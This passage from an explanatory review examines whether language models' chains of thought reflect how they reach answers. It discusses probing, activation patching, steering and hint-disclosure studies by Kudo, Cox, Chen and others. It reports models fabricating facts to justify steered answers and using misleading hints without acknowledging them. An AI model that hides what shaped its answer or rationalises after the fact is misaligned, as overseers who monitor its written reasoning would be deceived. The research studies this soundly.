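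| Yi-1.5-34B | 22.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.0% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Five unrelated or differently sized models have exactly 17.8% for A. Most likely, the probe found nothing useful and always predicted the same digit, which was correct in 17.8% of the test puzzles. The group's conclusion about the final answer therefore has good support. Even for Llama 3.1, which has the highest figure, the probe is wrong about three times in four.

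The conclusion is weaker for B, especially in the Qwen models. Their accuracy of 50% to 67% is far above chance, so their hidden states contain some information about the sum before the chain starts. But the same average could mean that the model computed B completely in half the puzzles, or that it narrowed B down to two likely digits in all of them. It is therefore more accurate to describe B as not yet reliably readable than as not yet computed.

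The new rule may make the probes understate what the model has calculated, whereas the old design could overstate it. Each digit is the result of only eleven expressions, and the rule removes some of these from training. A probe can fit the few that remain partly by memorising them, and then do badly on new expressions even if the model has calculated their values.

Under either design, a linear probe takes a single cell of the grid as input, so it misses a value that the model has spread over several tokens. It also misses a value stored in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A high score on unseen expressions is good evidence that the value is there, but a low score could mean that the model lacks it or stores it in some other way.

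The 90% threshold can mislead, as an experiment without a chain of thought shows. Qwen2.5-7B had to answer immediately and still solved 77.8% of the puzzles. With no written steps to rely on, it must have worked out most of those answers internally. Yet Kudo and colleagues found no position where a probe exceeded 90% accuracy for A or B, so t* does not exist for either variable in this setting. The best probe accuracy for A rose from 40.8% before the output to 80.7% during it, close to the model's own success rate.

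The same experiment suggests that Qwen2.5-7B postpones some of its calculation when the examples in its prompt include a chain of thought. Before any output, the best probe for B reached 69.1% when the model had to answer at once, compared with 50.5% when it was going to write out the steps. For A the figures were 40.8% and 17.9%. This delay fits the group's view that the calculation normally happens during the chain, but the model evidently does not need the chain for most of these puzzles.

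Kudo and colleagues examined the errors of Llama 3.2, the smallest of the nine models and the least accurate on Level 3. In some cases, a probe could read the right value before the model wrote a wrong one. The model may have calculated the value correctly and then failed to use it, or the probe may have assembled the value from information that the model never combined. Probing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

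## Whether the written steps cause the answer

Kudo and colleagues switched from probing to activation patching to find out what the final answer depends on. In the version published in March 2026, they found that once Qwen2.5-7B has written its chain of thought, its final answer depends on that chain and hardly at all on the problem statement. They call the chain faithful in this sense. Other researchers use the word differently, and several of their studies seem to contradict the group.

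### Swapping one equation at a time

The 2026 experiment uses pairs such as the running example, whose answer is 6, and its sister puzzle with "B=2+4", whose answer is 7. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the puzzle with answer 6 and save the hidden states for both the problem and the chain.
2. They run it on the puzzle with answer 7 and keep the text fixed up to the digit they want to test. For the final answer, the text ends in "B=6, A=1+B, A=1+6, A=", and the model supplies only the last digit.
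3. During this second run, they overwrite one block of hidden states, covering one equation and four neighbouring layers, with the saved states for the same block.
4. If the model now produces 6, the patch counts as a success. If it still produces 7, the answer counts as unchanged.

They repeat this for each block over 2,000 puzzles and plot the success rates as heat maps. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the chain switched the answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect. The effects were weak in some other model families, possibly because a block of four layers is too small. If a model holds the same value in many layers, the unpatched layers still carry the original.

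### Copying the last written value

The final answer depended most on the latest parts of the chain. Kudo and colleagues also tested digits in the middle of the chain, such as the 5 in "A=1+5". The model has already written "B=2+3", "B=5" and "A=1+B" by then, so it could get the 5 by adding 2 and 3 again or by copying it from "B=5". If it added them again, patching "B=2+3" should change the digit. But only patching "B=5" had a strong effect, so the model probably copies the value from where it last wrote it.

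This also helps explain why the problem statement matters so little. The expected chain repeats every equation the model needs, so by the end it can answer without going back to the problem. In one variant with a shorter format, Qwen2.5-7B wrote only "B=5, A=6" and still solved 99.5% of the puzzles. In that case its final answer must also depend on the problem, because the chain never says that A is 1+B. The weak effect of the problem statement is therefore partly due to the format the researchers chose.

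### Free writing and forced steps

The first two versions of the paper (December 2024 and April 2025) contain a different patching test, also on 2,000 puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B. Kudo and colleagues patched only the problem statement, either at the end of the second equation, where they could read B with their early probes, or at the question "A=?". They replaced all layers from the twelfth upwards at once. In one condition they also forced the model to continue with the unpatched puzzle's chain.

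| Patched part of the problem | Chain of thought | Switched to the other answer | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the second equation | Written freely | 100% | 0% |
| Question "A=?" | Written freely | 0% | 100% |
| End of the second equation | Original chain forced | 0% | 100% |

At the time, they took the 100% success rate as support for their view that the model calculates B in advance and that this value affects the answer. But the patched states may also carry the digit 3 itself. A model that copies "B=2+3" into its chain instead of "B=2+4" will reach 6 without calculating anything beforehand. The later probe results make this explanation more likely, because they no longer show that B can be reliably read before the chain.

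The forced chain shows which route the effect takes. Let H stand for the hidden states in the problem, z for the written chain and y for the final answer. There are two possible routes:

direct: H → y

through the chain: H → z → y

When the original chain was forced, which blocks the second route, the answer never switched. The 2026 experiment also holds the text fixed and gives much the same result for the problem statement. The early test replaced so many layers at once that blocks being too small is a less likely explanation for its result. Between versions, the group reversed its account of when models calculate but kept its finding that the answer follows the written chain.

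The published claim of faithfulness covers only the effect of the written steps (z) on the answer (y). Kudo and colleagues set aside the question of whether an earlier decision shaped the steps, and an experiment with fixed text could not answer it. The free-writing test shows that the steps depend on the model's hidden states at the problem text, but this must be true of any model that copies the equations correctly. The test does not show whether those states contain a decision about the answer or only the digits needed to work it out.

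Replacing Qwen2.5-7B's upper-layer states at the question "A=?" never changed the answer it went on to write. This is some evidence that the model had not already stored its answer for A in those states. It might still have stored the answer in lower layers or at an earlier token.

### Evidence that models decide first

*Post Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, 2025) looked for signs that Gemma-2 9B chooses its answer before writing its chain of thought. It used four yes/no tasks, including one that asks whether a sentence such as "LeBron James took a penalty kick" is plausible. Linear probes at the last token before the chain predicted the model's answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on every task except logical deduction. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

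Cox then pushed the model towards the opposite answer by steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's weights w to a hidden state x:

x → x + αw

Stronger steering changed more answers. Of 69 steered responses to the sports questions, 34 stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. In one, the model wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, and then judged it plausible that Rooney threw one. In another 31, the model invented a fact that supported the new answer, such as the claim that getting on base is common in football.

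The invented facts have two possible explanations. The model may be justifying an answer that was already fixed, or steering may have altered its information about sport, and it then reasons correctly from false premises. Cox considers the second explanation less likely. To make an implausible sentence plausible, the model has to invent a fact that matches the athlete to the action, and it used many different sports to do so.

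Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) extended this to five models, including an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. For that model, the probes reached 0.778 on logical deduction and at least 0.961 on the other three tasks. Across the models, steering flipped more than half of the answers. Random directions of the same strength also flipped many answers, but the probe's direction always flipped more. Random directions can do this because a disrupted model guesses, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time.

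Steering shows that the direction influences the answer, but it is less direct evidence that the model chose the answer before writing the first step. The researchers added the direction at every token after the prompt, so they changed the model's state throughout the writing and not just at the point where they had read the answer.

Cox and colleagues' test of the chain itself conflicts more directly with the group's results. When they replaced the chain with dots, models seldom changed their answer. When they replaced it with a chain that implied the opposite answer, models frequently kept the original. On the group's equation puzzles, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B followed the forced chain every time.

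Kudo and colleagues reply that a model can answer tasks like Cox's without written steps. The results for logical deduction fit this, since steps helped most there overall and the probes did worst. But on an anachronism-spotting task, steps raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, and the probe still predicted its answers with a perfect score of 1.000.

Qwen2.5-7B also solved 77.8% of the group's own puzzles without written steps. On the four yes/no tasks, where guessing would score about 50%, the instruction-tuned version scored between 75.2% and 87.0% without them. So the reply can't explain the whole difference.

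The content of the chains probably matters too. After "A=1+6, A=", only one digit makes sense, and the model has little information besides the chain. When the chain instead gives two facts about Wayne Rooney, the model's own knowledge of whether the sentence is plausible can compete with the written reasoning.

The definitions also differ. Cox counts reasoning as post hoc if an answer computed in advance influences the final one, even if the influence passes through the written steps. When the model invents facts and then draws the conclusion they support, its answer may well depend on the text, so the chain could be faithful under the group's definition even though its contents are false. A conclusion that contradicts the stated facts is harder to reconcile with either definition.

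### Predicting success before the first step

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) also read hidden states before the chain of thought begins. They trained a small neural network to predict from these states whether Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B would solve a mathematics problem correctly. On sets where half the answers were correct, the network's predictions were right 60% to 76.4% of the time.

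Kudo and colleagues reply that this predicts whether the model will succeed, not what its answer will be. A student can tell that an exam question looks manageable without having solved it. Afzal and colleagues' own figures support the reply. Without written steps, Llama solved only 9% to 26% of the problems, depending on the set, so it can't have had a ready answer to most of those it later got right. Part of the signal also comes from the wording of the problems. BERT, an older language model that Afzal and colleagues used as a text classifier, reached 69.1% on the olympiad problems, compared with 76.4% for the hidden states.

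### Influence without disclosure

Other studies test whether the chain mentions what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints into test questions and checked whether models acknowledged using them. Cox and colleagues report that the models did so in fewer than 20% of cases. Kudo and colleagues reply that this definition of faithfulness differs from their own, which is whether changing the chain would change the answer.

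How much a model leaves out depends on whether researchers examine only the answer shown to the user or also the reasoning written before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

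Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, measured both influence and disclosure, mainly on questions about common sense and analysis. They compared each model's answer before and after its chain. The chain changed the answer in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for distilled models, which learn from the written solutions of a stronger reasoning model. An unchanged answer does not prove that the steps were idle, because a model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice. They therefore also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step:

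c_i = P(final answer | question and first i steps)

A flat curve suggests the steps had little effect. The researchers then added misleading cues, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and selected the cases where the model adopted the suggested answer. In some distilled models, chains that never acknowledged the cue still raised the probability of that answer step by step. In reasoning models, the probability often started high and stayed there, even when the chain acknowledged the cue.

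Under the group's definition, a chain that affects the answer is faithful even if it hides a hint the model used, while one that discloses the hint but has no effect on the answer is unfaithful. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that causal dependence alone is not enough to define faithfulness. Kudo and colleagues cite that paper but do not answer the objection. Their puzzles are poorly suited to testing it, because they contain no hint to hide and the chain repeats every equation that determines the answer.

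In January 2026, *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues, cited the 2024 version as evidence that chains of thought often rationalise an answer after the fact. The published paper argues the opposite, and even the 2024 version found that the model followed the written steps when they conflicted with its hidden states.

### Reasoning without written steps

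None of the nine 2024 models in the timing study is a reasoning model. Studies of reasoning models find that, on some tasks, the model has an answer before it finishes writing its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes models that keep writing after a probe can read their final answer. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. Stopping once the probe could read the answer cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

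*Inducing Post-Hoc Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports post hoc reasoning on multiple-choice questions in three model families. At the punctuation after each option, the models encoded whether that option seemed correct, so they had begun to judge the options while reading them. An equation puzzle lists no options, so a model has to produce the value itself. Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model and had some success in reading its answer before the chain, but little in changing it by steering.

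The number of layers in a model partly determines how much it can work out without writing. As Pan and colleagues explain, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it has to produce a token. Written steps remove this limit because each new token gives the model another pass. The survey also describes experiments in which models solved problems after producing only dots, so extra tokens can help even when they have no meaning. In the group's puzzles, the content clearly matters as well, since patching a written value changed the answer even though the chain stayed the same length.

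A stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B might solve every Level 3 puzzle without steps, but that wouldn't show that it ignores its chain. Qwen2.5-7B followed the forced chain in all 2,000 puzzles, probably including many it could have solved without one. Whether a model uses its written steps is therefore a separate question from whether it needs them, and results from 2024 can't answer it for newer models. A researcher could run a simple version of the test without access to hidden states by giving a model the puzzle with "B=2+3", forcing it to continue from a chain with "B=2+4", and checking whether it answers 6 or 7.
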